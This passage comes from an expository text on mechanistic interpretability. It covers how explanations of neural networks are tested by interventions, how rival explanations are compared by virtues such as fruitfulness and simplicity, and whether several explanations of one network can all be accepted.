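Sutter and colleagues found that a complicated map did badly on names it had not seen in training. This suggests another reply: judge an explanation by its predictions about new interventions. The network does supply this standard, because once someone has fixed an algorithm and a map, anyone can make the swap and check the prediction.

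Interventions help to distinguish rival explanations when the explanations predict different results. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of one brain region become active. Each side might be working alone, both might be storing the same plan, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but it did not recover when they silenced both. The results suggest that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

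How many interventions this takes depends on how different the rivals are. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, define D* as the average evidence that one trial provides against the closest mechanism that would make a claim false, if the researchers choose their trials as well as possible. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most α, they need on average at least

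log(1/α) / D*

trials. For an error rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so if each trial provides 0.01 units of evidence, researchers need at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, the experiment can't distinguish the two mechanisms, and no number of trials will help.

Sometimes this kind of testing leads to a single answer. The researchers tested five language models on a task like the one about the mango. The models differ only in the random seed used in training. In each model, the researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the information needed for the answer. Each model has 144 heads, which can form 10,296 pairs, and in each model exactly one pair was enough. But this result depends on the share of swaps in which the researchers required a set of heads to succeed. When they required 95%, some of the models needed three heads.

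In seven larger language models, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims about circuits, usually with about as many interventions as they had predicted. This shows that people can rigorously test claims about mechanisms in models with billions of weights. However, several sets of heads can satisfy a claim such as "some set of three heads is enough", so establishing the claim doesn't show that the explanation is unique.

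### Choosing the better explanation

Two explanations might pass all the same tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest comparing their *explanatory virtues*, which are features that make an explanation more likely to be true. For example, a fruitful explanation correctly predicts observations that nobody had made when it was proposed.

A good explanation also connects observations instead of predicting each one separately. Suppose an explanation gives each of two outputs a probability of 1/2 but also implies that they will match. If they do match, the explanation gave that pair a probability of 1/2, whereas treating the outputs as unrelated would give it 1/4. The logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities measures how well the explanation connects the outputs. Here it is log₂(2), or 1 bit.

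An explanation should also be *hard to vary*, an idea that comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In *Evaluating Explanations*, this means that no small change to the explanation would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity,

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. This is the same trade-off as in the minimum description length principle, applied to small changes. An explanation isn't hard to vary if it contains a special exception that adds more bits of complexity than it saves in fit.

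To use this formula, we have to measure complexity. We could count the things an explanation mentions, measure its length, or find the shortest program that generates it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Even the length depends on the language. Here are two ways to compute XOR:

- (*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)
- (*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

If our basic operations are "and", "or" and "not", the first formula uses four operations and the second uses five. If they are instead "or" and "but not", the second needs only three, because it becomes (*a* but not *b*) or (*b* but not *a*). The first still needs four, because we have to write "*a* and *b*" as "*a* but not (*a* but not *b*)". The weights of an XOR network don't determine which list of operations we should use.

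Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can solve the problem. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether we should dismiss an explanation just because it involves one more unit than a completely different one. Fruitfulness doesn't have this weakness, because we can run the network to check whether a new prediction is correct.

Simplicity would be better evidence if we knew that training tends to produce simple algorithms, in some definite sense of "simple". But Simon and colleagues note that researchers in mechanistic interpretability don't yet share even a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

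### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we don't need to choose one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes constructive empiricism, the philosophical position that a theory only has to be right about what we can observe. A constructive empiricist could use the patterns found by a sparse autoencoder to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

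Different explanations of a network are often compatible. "It points to the smaller number" and "it subtracts one number from the other" are both true of the ten-weight network, and they answer different questions. Even the rival matches in the XOR network can all be correct. Copying the values of some units has the same effect as changing a variable in one algorithm, and copying the values of other units has the same effect as changing a variable in a different algorithm. Both facts follow from the weights, but the weights don't determine which algorithm should count as the one the network uses.

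Whether a network has one correct explanation matters less if the goal is only to predict what an intervention will do. Researchers can test two explanations that disagree about an untried intervention by trying it. If the explanations agree about every possible intervention, it is unclear what more anyone would learn by finding out which one is correct.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that a network can have many interpretations, but ask whether two networks share one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two networks share an interpretation, they make variants of each network by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task. They then check whether the internal activations of one network's variants are about as similar to those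 of the other network as to those of the network they were made from.

Researchers tested a score for how similarly two networks work, using networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks that used the same method had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. The test can therefore show that two networks probably work the same way before anyone knows how they work. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one instead.

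Sun and Toneva have to choose a level of detail and a set of permitted maps before they can say whether two interpretations are equivalent. They show that their definition of equivalence fails without a level of detail, and they cite Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a reason to restrict the maps. In their experiments, they compared activations using linear functions, partly because these are easy to compute. Two networks that use the same method but store their intermediate results in different nonlinear ways might therefore appear to work differently.
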